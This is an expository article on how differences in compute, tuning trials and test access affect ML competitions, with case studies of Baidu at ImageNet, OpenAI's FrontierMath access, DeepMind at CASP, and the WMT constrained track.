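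The rules also equalise only the trials that count towards the score. The main training tasks are public, and entrants may submit five exact settings instead of a range, so a rich team could run thousands of trials beforehand to choose those five. To discourage this, the organisers also tested each entry on altered versions of the tasks, created after submissions closed. When they recalculated the ranking without these hidden tests, only two entries swapped places. This suggests that few entrants had tailored their settings too closely to the public tasks, although the hidden tests may have deterred others from doing so.

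*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest results, from a revised self-tuning track with 13 entries and nine training tasks. An updated Schedule-Free AdamW came first. The runner-up was nominally AdEMAMix, a newer method that gradually adds a second, slower average of past training signals. But its entrants had set the second average to phase in over 500,000 steps, and the longest task lasted only about 113,000, so it hardly took effect and the entry was in practice a well-tuned AdamW. An entry that did use the second average came twelfth.

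Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues also ran 100 settings for each of four optimizers and calculated the expected best score for every budget from 1 to 100 trials. With up to five trials, DiLoCo did best, because only 1% of its settings failed badly. About 70% of settings failed for both Muon and NAdamW, a close relative of AdamW, but both overtook DiLoCo as the budget grew.

The ranking also depended on whether each task got its own settings. On a scale where 2 means reaching the target in half the allowed time, NAdamW scored 0.99 and Muon 0.93 when all nine tasks used the same settings. With the best settings for each task, Muon scored 1.97 and NAdamW 1.51. A contest that bans tuning for each task would therefore pick a different winner from one that allows plenty of it.

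### Reporting scores against budget

No single budget is the right one, so Dodge and colleagues recommend publishing the whole curve of expected best score against number of trials. This needs no extra training, because a team can estimate the probabilities in the formula from the trials it has already run. Some researchers now report their tuning in detail. *Optimizers for Diffusion Models* (2026), which compares ways to train image and text generators, gave every optimizer the same number of trials on each dataset, either 100 or 50. It also reports the full search and the total compute used, about 1,400 GPU-hours.

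Reporting just the number of trials would help readers interpret a ranking. Dodge and colleagues point out that if a method with a small budget beats one with a large budget, giving the winner more trials would not change the result. If the method with the large budget wins, the cause could be the method, the budget or both. A win by two students over a company is therefore better evidence for the students' method than a win by the company would be for the company's method.

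*Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) showed that the original formula for estimating a method's expected best score after a given number of trials is biased and tends to give values that are too low. The formula treats the observed scores as if they were all the scores the method could produce. If a team runs four trials and gets 70, 76, 78 and 84, it puts the expected best of four at 82, although the team's actual best was 84. The paper offers an unbiased alternative.

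*Show Your Work with Confidence* (Lourie, Cho and He, 2023) found that tuning curves from too few trials can contradict each other, and developed exact margins of error for them. These margins can be very wide. In one test in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima* (2025), margins calculated from 48 trials were too wide to be useful for budgets above 8 trials. A small team may therefore have too few trials to draw a reliable curve. The 2025 paper proposes a method for extrapolating beyond the trials a team has run, but it relies on assumptions about how scores behave near the best settings.

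A larger problem is that teams count their own trials. An organiser who receives only answers, or a finished model, can't check the number. Teams may also disagree in good faith about whether to count runs they stopped early, tests on a smaller model or last year's experiments. Hao and colleagues found that many authors had used more GPUs than their papers reported, which gives some reason to doubt teams' own counts.

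Two methods given the same number of trials can also use very different amounts of computing time. In the film-review experiment, one trial took 1.6 seconds for logistic regression and 39 seconds for the neural network. The formula also assumes that settings are chosen at random, while good tuning software uses earlier results to choose the next setting. A grid with five values for each of six settings has 15,625 combinations, but Melis and colleagues' software found its best settings for one such model in about 1,500 trials.

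People who know which settings to try need fewer trials. In *Black Magic in Deep Learning*, Anand, Wang and colleagues (2020) asked 31 people to tune the same image classifier, with the same GPU and a two-hour limit. Participants with more months of experience tended to reach higher accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.60) in fewer attempts, while novices mostly guessed. Even among the experts, final accuracy differed by up to 5%. The study was small and covered only one task, and experienced people may differ from novices in other ways.

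Dodge and colleagues concede that it is often impossible to measure how much a team's past experience influenced which settings it searched. A company that trains similar models every week has this experience before a contest opens. A limit on trials could even make that experience more valuable, because a team that uses five of its ten trials to learn what its rival already knows has only five left for tuning its model.

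## Extra access to the test: Baidu at ImageNet and OpenAI at FrontierMath

A team that can score its tuning trials on the hidden test set, as well as on development data, can pick the version that happens to do best on those particular questions. Two large companies have had more of this access than their rivals. In 2015 a team at the Chinese search company Baidu broke the submission limit of the ImageNet image-recognition contest. In 2024 OpenAI paid for the FrontierMath mathematics benchmark and received most of the questions and solutions.

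### Baidu and the ImageNet test server

The ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge was a yearly contest whose best-known task was to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Entrants trained on about 1.2 million labelled photographs and were tested on another 100,000, whose labels the organisers withheld. Between contests, teams could upload answers to a test server for scoring. The usual measure was top-5 error, the share of photographs for which none of a system's five best guesses was right. The upload page carried the rule: "Please note that you cannot make more than 2 submissions per week."

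On 19 May 2015 the organisers announced that one group had got round the limit of two submissions a week by creating several accounts. On 2 June they identified the group as Baidu in a fuller statement (ImageNet, 2015). Baidu's team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015, when the limit would have allowed about 48. The team made more than 40 of these submissions in five days in March.

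Baidu's team had the hardware to make use of so many submissions. In *Deep Image*, Wu, Yan and colleagues (2015) describe a purpose-built supercomputer with 144 GPUs and call their approach "brute force". A student with one graphics card could hardly have trained 40 new versions in a week, so a submission limit mostly restrains teams with a lot of compute. When such a team ignores the limit, it gains extra access to the test on top of its advantage in compute.

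The organisers told Baidu that its results were not directly comparable with other teams' and asked it not to submit again for 12 months. Ren Wu, who led the team, apologised for a "mistake". Baidu then held an inquiry and dismissed him. Baidu (2015) said in a letter to staff, signed by its chief scientist Andrew Ng, that Wu had directed junior engineers to exceed the limit. Some of them had heard rumours that other organisations used several accounts too. Baidu also admitted that the team, specialists in computer systems, had not understood why repeated testing was a problem.

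Wu denied cheating. In an email quoted in AIwire's *Ex-Baidu Researcher Ren Wu Denies Wrongdoing* (2015), he argued that the limit applied to each person, so his paper's five authors could have submitted about 260 times. The wording on the upload page allowed this reading. But a limit per person would give a team more tests for each member it added, an objection that *A Look into Machine Learning's First Cheating Scandal* raises on behalf of smaller universities and companies. Wu also conceded that the team had twice made more than ten submissions in a week, which broke the rule even under his interpretation.

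### How much the extra submissions could have gained

Baidu reported an error rate of 4.58%, against 4.82% for Google and 4.94% for Microsoft. Its lead over Google was about 240 photographs out of 100,000.

The organisers described two ways extra submissions could help. One was submitting many very similar systems and keeping the best scorer, which they thought could give "a small but potentially significant advantage". With an error rate near 4.6%, chance moves a score on 100,000 photographs by roughly 0.07 percentage points either way. If 200 equally good systems made independent mistakes, the luckiest would beat the average by about 0.18 points, compared with about 0.15 points for the luckiest of the 48 that the rule allowed. Both figures shrink in practice because variants of one system tend to fail on the same photographs. This kind of luck therefore can't explain much of Baidu's lead,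 and the submissions over the limit would have added very little to it.

The other way was to use the test scores to decide which methods to develop further. Nobody can measure how much this helped without the team's records. Baidu's error fell by 1.4 points in all from the 5.98% it had announced earlier, and most of that was probably real progress. It is unknown whether Baidu would have passed Google without the extra tests.

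### How repeated scoring leaks the answers

Each score reveals a little about the hidden answers, so a team that collects enough scores can reconstruct some of those answers. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that works without reading the questions, for example on a test with 1,000 yes/no questions and a server that reports exact scores.

1. The attacker submits a sheet of random answers. It will get about 500 right, but usually a few more or fewer.
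2. If the score is above 500, the attacker keeps the sheet. If it is below, the attacker reverses every answer, so that a sheet with 490 right becomes one with 510 right. (Blum and Hardt simply discard the bad sheets, and the reversal comes from a later version of the attack.)
3. The attacker repeats this many times. The sheets now average about 51.3% right.
4. For each question, the attacker submits the answer that most of the sheets give.

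Each sheet is barely better than a coin toss, but their small advantages add up in the vote. With 100 sheets the final answers will be about 60% right, and with 1,000 about 79%. Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, ran the attack on 1,000 questions and reached about 80%. The attacker has learned nothing about the task and would score 50% on new questions.

The leak grows with the number of submissions, k, and shrinks with the number of test questions, n. Blum and Hardt show that the false gain can reach the order of √(k/n). On 100,000 yes/no questions, 200 submissions would raise a guesser's score only from 50% to about 51.4%. Nobody accused Baidu of such an attack, but a team that keeps any change that raises its test score is doing a milder version of the same thing, perhaps without realising it.

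### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt propose telling entrants less about their scores. Their leaderboard, the Ladder, compares each new score with the team's best so far. If the new score is better by more than a fixed margin, the Ladder publishes it, rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin. Otherwise it shows the old best again. With a margin of one point and a best score of 80, a submission that scores 80.6 still shows as 80, while one that scores 81.4 shows as 81. The random sheets in the attack differ by only a point or two, so the attacker almost never learns which scored better.

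With a suitable margin, the published best score is very unlikely to differ from the true one by more than about

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

times a constant. Because k appears only inside the logarithm, even a huge number of submissions does little harm. Blum and Hardt also designed a version that sets its own margin according to whether an improvement is statistically significant. They ran it on 1,785 real submissions from a contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions. The top of the ranking hardly changed, and the differences were not statistically significant.

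The Ladder would not have dealt with Baidu, however, because its simplest form keeps a separate record for each team and assumes that nobody has several accounts. Zheng found that when somebody does, the bound on the error grows with the cube root of the number of accounts, so thirty accounts would make it about three times as large. If an attacker opens a new account for every submission, the Ladder gives no protection. Blum and Hardt offer a variant that doesn't need this assumption, because it compares each entry with the scores already on the leaderboard, whoever submitted them.

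The guarantee also requires many test questions. By Zheng's estimate, a leaderboard needs about 1,000 questions to be reliable to within 10 percentage points and about a million for one point. The same rule gives roughly two points for 100,000 questions, and a leaderboard with that precision would probably have shown Baidu, Google and Microsoft as tied. This is a worst-case figure for deliberate attacks, but a quarter of a point was a very small difference to treat as a victory.

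Kaggle uses a simpler defence. It splits the hidden test set in two, shows entrants their scores on one part during the contest, and decides the winner on the other. Fitting the first part too closely therefore gains an entrant nothing in the final ranking.

### What happened on fresh tests

Researchers have also checked how often the problem these attacks demonstrate occurs in practice. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected 10,000 new photographs by following ImageNet's original procedure, then tested dozens of published models on them. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models stayed in almost the same order. Each point gained on the old set corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one, whereas the newest models should have lost the most if years of tuning had merely fitted the old photographs. Recht and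 colleagues conclude that the new photographs were slightly harder and that reuse of the old set had done little damage.

"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" reports how models scored on a rebuilt version of ImageNet's validation set, whose labels are public, rather than of the hidden test set on the server. Researchers could score themselves on the original validation set as often as they liked, so rebuilding it gave a harsher check in one respect than rebuilding the hidden test set would have. But the new set had a margin of error of about one point, too large to reveal much about gaps as small as Baidu's. The model that ranked first on the old photographs, with 82.9%, came third on the new ones, and the model that had ranked fourth, with 82.5%, came first, but the new set could not reliably separate the two.

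Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), compared scores on the visible and hidden parts of the test set in 120 Kaggle competitions. They found little sign that entrants had overfitted to the visible part, even in contests with tens of thousands of submissions. The effect among the top entries was typically below one percentage point. The exceptions mostly had very small test sets or a non-random split, and Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum.

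*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) cites both studies as evidence that rankings survive heavy reuse of a test. This is a fair reading of Recht and colleagues, but Roelofs and colleagues deliberately compared scores rather than ranks, because entrants with nearly equal scores swap places by chance. Kaggle also limits how often people can submit, so its record shows that tests hold up well under a limit, but is weaker evidence that limits are unnecessary.

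Neither study covers a contest in which one team has much more access than the others. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, come closest. They trained 36,000 models on two image tasks and three language tasks, with eight designs per task, and tried 30 random settings in each run. Choosing every design's settings on the test set instead of separate validation data barely changed the ranking, with only two of the 40 entries moving up. When they tuned one design at a time on the test set and its rivals on validation data, 18 of the 40 moved up.

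Even a small advantage can change the ranking if it is exclusive, but a shared one mostly cancels out. Extra access matters most when the test is small and the leaders are close. On CIFAR-10, the larger of the two image tasks, choosing on the test set raised accuracy by only 0.08 to 0.18 points, and one design of eight overtook a rival. On the language tasks, the gains were mostly between half a point and two points, the designs were closer together, and 14 of 24 designs moved up.

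### OpenAI and FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems from Epoch AI that typically take a specialist several hours each to solve. Epoch AI keeps nearly all of them private so that AI developers can't train on them.

According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned the 300 problems at the core of the benchmark and owns them. It could see the problems and their solutions, except for a planned holdout of 50, for which it would receive only the questions. Epoch AI may test any company's model on the set and publish the result, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

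The public learned this in stages. When Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024, its contract barred it from naming OpenAI without permission. OpenAI gave permission shortly before presenting its o3 model that December. Epoch AI then disclosed the partnership, but not who owned the problems or who could see them. It explained those terms in January 2025, after the funding drew criticism online. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that most had expected only Epoch AI to use their work.

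Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI, replying to the post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, said that the two organisations had verbally agreed not to use the material for training. He also cited the holdout as a safeguard, but Epoch AI was still finalising the holdout when it published its clarification, so it could not have been used to check the score OpenAI had announced for o3 a month earlier.

That score was just over 25%, when other models solved about 2% of the problems. In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the public version of o3, which scored about 10%.

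Ordinary differences between the two tests could explain the drop. OpenAI used a great deal of inference compute for its own test, the released model was not the one it had tested in December, and Epoch AI used a later and larger set of problems. The drop shows that a developer's own score can be a poor guide to what customers get, but it doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the problems.

OpenAI could also have benefited without training on the problems. It could have run FrontierMath on several versions of a model and kept the best, or used the results to decide which kinds of mathematics to work on. The ImageNet organisers described the same two advantages, and a promise not to train on the problems rules out neither. OpenAI staff said publicly that they had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o3. There is no evidence that this is false, but outsiders cannot check it.

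A holdout allows a partial check. If a company has trained on the problems it can see, its models should do better on those than on the rest. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* gives figures for the hardest part of the benchmark, which was added later. OpenAI could see 28 of its 48 problems, with solutions. In two runs, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems at least once, including five of the 20 that OpenAI had never seen. That is 25% of the unseen problems and 11% of the seen ones, the opposite of what misuse would produce. With so few problems, however, the difference could easily be due to chance, and the unseen problems may be easier. Comparing other companies' models on the same two groups would help show whether they are, because those companies had seen neither group.

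### FrontierMath in 2026

OpenAI still has privileged access to FrontierMath. On 12 June 2026 Epoch AI released a second version of the benchmark, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems. It now has 338 problems, of which 12 are public, and OpenAI has exclusive access to a subset of the rest. Epoch AI discloses this access beside the scores. Our World in Data, which republishes the scores, also tells readers that OpenAI paid for a test on which its own models compete.

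The access has not kept OpenAI permanently ahead. Digital Applied (2026) reported in June that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the hardest tier with about 88%, roughly ten points ahead of the next model. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since set a record on Epoch AI's wider index of mathematical ability. A company can evidently reach the top without seeing the problems. These results don't show whether seeing them has ever raised OpenAI's scores, since nobody knows what its models would have scored without the access.

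### A broken rule and an exclusive contract

Baidu's team broke a rule that applied to everyone, and the organisers could find the breach in their server records, warn readers about the result and ask the team to stay away. OpenAI broke no known rule of the benchmark, but it had a contract that its competitors lacked, and Epoch AI could not offer them the same access without OpenAI's consent.

OpenAI had far more information than Baidu. Baidu got one score for each upload, while OpenAI had questions with full solutions and could test its models on its own machines as often as it liked, leaving no record with Epoch AI. Yet only Baidu was punished, because contest rules cover what entrants do but seldom what a sponsor may see. For readers, the main problem at FrontierMath was that OpenAI's access was disclosed late, so anyone who saw the o3 score in December 2024 could reasonably have assumed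 that OpenAI had never seen the test.

OpenAI's money also paid for a benchmark that other researchers wanted. Hundreds of original problems at this level are expensive, and Epoch AI says it approached several potential funders before it reached the agreement. A university group would struggle to pay for such a benchmark, let alone negotiate access to one. But a sponsor doesn't need the solutions to fund a test, and Epoch AI could have held back a finished set of problems before any company announced a score.

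Epoch AI has chosen different terms for a newer collection of unsolved problems. It charges for access to the programs that check proposed solutions, but commits to grant that access uniformly and to give no one exclusive rights. The fee still favours richer groups. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes another set of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. AI systems must prove or disprove them within a fixed budget, and a sponsor can't see the solutions in advance because nobody had found them when Epoch AI chose the problems.

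## DeepMind at the CASP protein structure assessment

The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) is a contest, held every two years since 1994, in which researchers predict protein structures that have not yet been published. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Reading the order of the amino acids is easy, but finding the shape by experiment can take months or years, so researchers try to compute the shape from the order. Google's AI company DeepMind first entered in 2018 and won. In 2020 it won by so much that the organisers regarded the problem as solved for single proteins. By the next round, most of the leading groups were using DeepMind's system.

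### How CASP works

The organisers' report on the 2020 round, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021), describes the procedure. Experimental laboratories offer structures they have not yet made public, and entrants receive only the amino acid sequences. Human groups usually have three weeks to return a predicted structure, while automatic servers, which reply without human help, have 72 hours. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental structures.

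Entrants see no scores until the contest is over, so Baidu's extra accounts would not have helped it at CASP. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* reports that 56 research groups in 15 countries supplied the 101 targets for the 2024 round, so it would be hard for one sponsor to obtain all the answers.

The main measure of accuracy is GDT_TS, which runs from 0 to 100. Assessors lay the predicted structure over the real one and look at one carbon atom in each amino acid. As *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* explains, they find the percentage of these atoms that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of the correct position, then average the four percentages. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the width of a hydrogen atom.)

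GDT_TS = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4

If 60% of the atoms are within 1 ångström, 80% within 2, 90% within 4 and 98% within 8, the score is 82. Random predictions score about 20, and a prediction with the right overall shape scores about 50. Kryshtafovych and colleagues consider a score above 90 competitive with experiment, because experiments have errors too.

CASP ranks entries by converting each GDT_TS into a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which an entry beats the average, and adding up the z-scores over all targets. An entry can include five predictions for each target, but the totals below count only the one its builders marked as their first choice, so no entry benefits from having its best prediction picked after the answers are known.

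### The results of 2018 and 2020

These are the top four entries in CASP's *TS Analysis* for 2018 and CASP's *TS Analysis* for 2020:

| Place | 2018 entry | Total | 2020 entry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | DeepMind (as A7D) | 120.4 | DeepMind (as AlphaFold2) | 244.0 |
| 2 | Zhang | 107.6 | BAKER | 90.8 |
| 3 | MULTICOM | 99.5 | BAKER-experimental | 89.0 |
| 4 | QUARK | 91.0 | FEIG-R2 | 72.5 |

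All the entries below DeepMind's in this table came from university laboratories. In 2018 DeepMind's total was only 12% higher than that of Yang Zhang's group at the University of Michigan. Its lead was clearer on the hardest proteins, those unlike any known structure. Mohammed AlQuraishi, an academic who also competed that year, estimated that the best score on those proteins had risen about twice as much as it usually did between rounds (AlQuraishi (2018), *AlphaFold @ CASP13*). The runner-up had also made about half of that improvement. He also pointed out that academics had advanced the field about as much between 2014 and 2016, with little newspaper coverage.

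DeepMind won by a far larger margin in 2020. *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (AlQuraishi, 2020) reports a median GDT_TS of 92.4 for DeepMind's second system, AlphaFold 2. Two years earlier, AlQuraishi had not expected most predictions to pass 90 until the late 2020s. On the hardest proteins the median was 87, 25 points above the next-best predictions, according to a *Science* report quoted in the mailing-list thread *alpha-Fold 2?* (2020). Another group scored higher than AlphaFold 2 on only four targets.

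DeepMind entered as a human group, according to its later paper *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, so it had three weeks for each target instead of 72 hours. But the academic groups it beat by a wide margin had three weeks too.

Not every large technology company did well. An entry called BaiduUSA ranked 77th of 146 by the same total in 2020. Even counting only the targets it attempted, its average was slightly below the field's. The ranking doesn't show how many people or machines Baidu assigned to the task.

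### What DeepMind had

DeepMind's 2018 team was small. AlQuraishi put it at about ten researchers, most of them specialists in machine learning, though the team's paper, *Protein structure prediction using multiple deep neural networks* (Senior, Evans and colleagues), has 19 authors. They include David Jones of University College London, whose own laboratory's entry came 20th that year, so the company had some of the academic field's expertise. DeepMind had started work on the problem in 2016. Its AlphaFold 2 paper, published in *Nature* in July 2021, has 34 authors.

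That paper reports that the final model was trained on 128 cores of Google's TPU chips for about eleven days, or some 34,000 core-hours. This is less than a tenth of the machine time that AlgoPerf's organisers spent on scoring entries, although the chips differ. An academic with four GPUs, each as fast as one of those cores, would still need almost a year for a single run. These figures cover only the final training. DeepMind also tried and abandoned other designs, and the paper doesn't report how much compute they used.

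DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 largely on public data. Biologists have deposited experimental structures in the Protein Data Bank for decades, and anyone can download them, along with large collections of protein sequences. DeepMind added to these data by using an early version of AlphaFold 2 to predict structures for about 350,000 more sequences. It then trained the system again on a mixture of experimental structures and confident predictions. Any group with a good enough model and enough computing time could have done the same.

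### Four explanations

Decades of public data made DeepMind's win possible, but universities had access to the same data. DeepMind's advantage over them must have come from its ideas, engineering staff, compute or some mixture of these.

AlQuraishi's 2018 essay explains that the best methods of the time began by lining up the sequences of related proteins from many species. If two positions in the chain tend to mutate together, they probably touch in the folded protein. Academic groups had developed this approach over the previous seven years or so. They used it to predict which pairs of positions were in contact, then passed those predictions to a separate program that folded the chain.

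AlphaFold instead predicted how far apart each pair was, giving a probability for each of a range of distances. It then adjusted the chain step by step until the chain's shape fitted these probabilities as well as possible. This method was simpler than the usual folding programs. DeepMind's researchers tried more complicated methods first and did not discover that this one worked until halfway through the 2018 contest.

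University groups already had much of this. A few weeks before the results came out, Jinbo Xu had published a method that predicted distances, but it kept only the most likely distance for each pair and folded the chain in a fairly basic way. Zhang's group still predicted contacts but had an excellent folding program. AlQuraishi thought that a combination of the two might have rivalled AlphaFold. Nobody had built one, because the groups competed and kept their methods secret until each round was over. The field therefore shared its discoveries only once every two years, while DeepMind's researchers could presumably share theirs with each other all the time.

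Staff and compute mattered because they let DeepMind test many designs quickly. This is the same advantage that extra tuning trials give, extended from a method's settings to the whole method. AlQuraishi doubted that the team would have found its simple solution without testing so many designs so quickly. He attributed about half of AlphaFold's improvement to its ideas and half to the engineering of its neural network. This split is an expert's impression from the week of the conference, not a measurement.

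He called the result an "indictment of academic science". Dozens of groups, with perhaps a few hundred researchers between them, had lost to about ten newcomers. Besides the secrecy, he blamed the fact that universities had almost no well-paid research engineers who could train models on large systems. But he was harsher about drug companies, which had far more money than any university group and an obvious use for the results, yet had put almost nothing into the problem. The essay therefore only weakly supports the idea that industry as a whole had an advantage, because it describes one company that had machine learning expertise, engineers and compute, and chose to use them on proteins.

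### How quickly others caught up

The later results of DeepMind's rivals help show whether it won mainly through its ideas or because it had more compute. Once DeepMind had explained how its system worked, rivals should have caught up soon if ideas were the main reason, and stayed behind if compute was.

After the 2018 contest, DeepMind had no plans to release its code, but it gave two talks detailed enough for many groups to reproduce its results. By 2020 other groups had passed its 2018 accuracy. Even the automatic servers, with their 72-hour deadline, performed about as well as the best groups of any kind had in 2018. This suggests that universities had enough compute for the first AlphaFold once they knew the method, although some of their progress may have been independent of DeepMind.

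DeepMind disclosed much less about AlphaFold 2 at first. AlQuraishi complained that its talk at the 2020 conference "barely resembled a methods talk". He could still make out two important changes:

- Earlier systems had condensed the related sequences into statistics about pairs of positions. AlphaFold 2 worked on the sequences themselves and returned to them repeatedly, using its latest guess at the structure to decide which ones to concentrate on.
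- DeepMind had trained the whole system together, so an error in the final structure led to corrections in every part.

Academics had already tried training everything together in two systems, one of them AlQuraishi's own, but both used much less information from related proteins and neither was competitive.

David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington tried to build a similar system from this outline. After about seven months, in the summer of 2021, it had RoseTTAFold, which approached AlphaFold 2's accuracy without matching it. Knowing what had worked evidently helped a great deal, even without the details. However, the laboratory had taken second and third place in 2020, so a typical university group could hardly have done this as quickly.

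In July 2021 DeepMind published a full description of AlphaFold 2, with the trained parameters and the code for running it, but not the code for training it. A team led by AlQuraishi's group then wrote its own training code and trained a copy, OpenFold, from scratch that matched the original's accuracy. This is the most direct evidence that AlphaFold 2 did not depend on anything only DeepMind had. Compute still mattered, because OpenFold also needed a large cluster, but an academic project could get one once it knew the work would succeed. DeepMind had taken the greater risk of paying for experiments that might have failed.

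Most groups didn't need to retrain anything because they could download AlphaFold 2 and build on it. *Tertiary structure assessment at CASP15* (2023) reports that no group stood out in the 2022 round. The three leading entries were UM-TBM and Yang-Server, both from universities, and PEZYFoldings, from a Japanese computer company. The order varied with the task. In CASP's *Interdomain Predictions Analysis*, which ranks predictions of how the separate parts of a large protein fit together, UM-TBM came first and PEZYFoldings, which attempted 15 of the 20 targets, came fourth.

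Most of the best entries used AlphaFold 2 in some form. "Everyone is using AlphaFold," Zhang says in Nature's *After AlphaFold*. Many of the top groups improved its predictions by searching harder for related sequences and testing different sets of them.

DeepMind did not enter in 2022, which makes the universities' return to the top less impressive. The scores had also become harder to tell apart, because nobody can lead by 25 points when most predictions are nearly as accurate as an experiment. This ceiling limits how far ahead a leader can get, but the other groups were able to reach AlphaFold 2's level within two years because DeepMind had released the system.

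The win did not drive academics out of the contest either, as AlQuraishi had feared it might. CASP attracted 97 research groups in 2020 and 110 in 2024. The released model may have helped, because it gave small groups a strong starting point.

### AlphaFold 3 and the 2024 round

DeepMind was less open with its next system, AlphaFold 3, which also handles DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. It described the system in *Nature* in May 2024 but did not release the code. Researchers could use AlphaFold 3 only through a website, which limited daily use and prohibited commercial use. More than a thousand scientists signed a letter of protest. In November 2024 DeepMind released the code and offered the trained parameters to academics on request.

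The 2024 CASP round fell between these dates, so its entrants could use AlphaFold 3 but not modify it. That access was enough for some of them to beat it. Three entries from Jianyi Yang's laboratory at Shandong University took the top three places for single proteins, and *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* attributes their success partly to how well they used AlphaFold 3. In CASP's *TS Analysis* for that year, the best of the three scored a total of 36.4. Arne Elofsson's group at Stockholm University submitted AlphaFold 3's predictions from the website with little intervention, and these scored 18.5, placing 13th of 110.

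By 2024, the differences between entries had become small. Yang's best entry averaged about half a standard deviation above the field on each target, compared with 2.65 for AlphaFold 2 in 2020. A standard entry from ColabFold, a free version of AlphaFold 2, scored almost exactly the field's average on the targets it attempted.

Universities also led on complexes, structures made of several molecules. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* reports that entries from one laboratory at the University of Missouri took four of the top five places in the main stage. AlphaFold 3 was slightly better than AlphaFold 2 on complexes, but the difference disappeared when groups used AlphaFold 2 to generate a very large number of candidate structures and chose among them (Elofsson 2025, *AlphaFold3 at CASP16*). Groups without access to the newer model could therefore make up for it with extra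 inference compute, but only if they had enough computing time.

The organisers tried to remove this advantage in an additional stage of the 2024 contest. They gave everyone about 8,000 structures for each target, so that groups would compete only on choosing the best one. In a separate test, entrants had to use related sequences that the organisers had collected, so that no group benefited from a more thorough search. Both are sensible ways to separate a method from the resources behind it, but few groups took part and the experiments had design problems, so the assessors learned little.

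Several other developers soon released models similar to AlphaFold 3, including the Boltz and Chai families that *Practical Outcomes From CASP16 for Users in Need of Biomolecular Structure Prediction* mentions. DeepMind had delayed its rivals by withholding the code, but it had not stopped them. Its advantage was very large in 2020, but how long it lasted depended heavily on how much the company published. The same may not be true in fields where the training data are private, since rivals could read a full description of the winning system and still be unable to rebuild it.

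### The 2026 round

The organisers of CASP's 2026 round chose targets that existing systems handle badly, such as antibodies attached to the molecules they recognise. In the call for targets, they told laboratories that a protein is probably too easy if AlphaFold 3 can predict it well. This makes it harder to score well just by running AlphaFold 3.

The rules that CASP (2026) published also require some openness. Groups that don't submit an abstract describing their method receive no recognition from the assessors and can't give a talk at the conference. An abstract provides much less than code or trained parameters would, but it gives other groups at least the kind of outline that Baker's laboratory worked from in 2021.

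DeepMind has kept a role in CASP. John Jumper, who led AlphaFold 2, sits on its scientific advisory board. In July 2025 the company agreed to a one-time gift that would fund CASP for about twelve months, according to a report in the health news outlet STAT relayed by the forum user boboviz (2025). A past winner would therefore be funding the contest, much as OpenAI funded FrontierMath. The potential conflict of interest is smaller at CASP because the experimental laboratories keep the answers and independent assessors judge the entries.

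The first results came out at the end of November 2026. According to China's National Supercomputer Centre in Tianjin, its joint team with Nankai University took first place in several categories, including single proteins, antibody complexes and protein complexes overall (Mao and Yang, 2026, *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*). The team's system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs in parallel and selects the best resulting structure. The team optimised it on Tianhe, a supercomputer that can perform about a billion billion calculations a second. Few company teams, let alone typical university laboratories, have access to such a machine. Other groups may be able to copy EnsembleFold's design from a published description but could still lack the compute to run it on the same scale.

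## Machine translation at WMT and its constrained track

CASP lets every team use as much computing power as it can find. WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, tries to make entry easier for smaller teams by running a constrained track beside an unconstrained one. In its main shared task, the general translation task, entrants translate unseen documents and human judges score the results. The constrained track limited which texts entrants could train on until 2025, when it began limiting the size of the finished model instead. The best constrained system that year came from the Chinese technology company Tencent, so the new limit did not prevent an industry team from leading the track.

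### From a limit on data to a limit on size

For many years, entrants in WMT's constrained track could train only on texts from the organisers' list. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) reports that by 2024 the organisers also limited which pre-trained models these entrants could start from. A shared list prevents a company from using translations it has bought or collected from customers. But a richer team can still train larger models on the same texts, run more tuning trials or combine more systems.

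In 2025 the organisers changed the conditions for constrained entries. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, list three:

- The final model has at most 20 billion parameters.
- The team publishes the model's trained parameters under an open-source licence.
- The team uses only models and training data that are publicly available under such licences.

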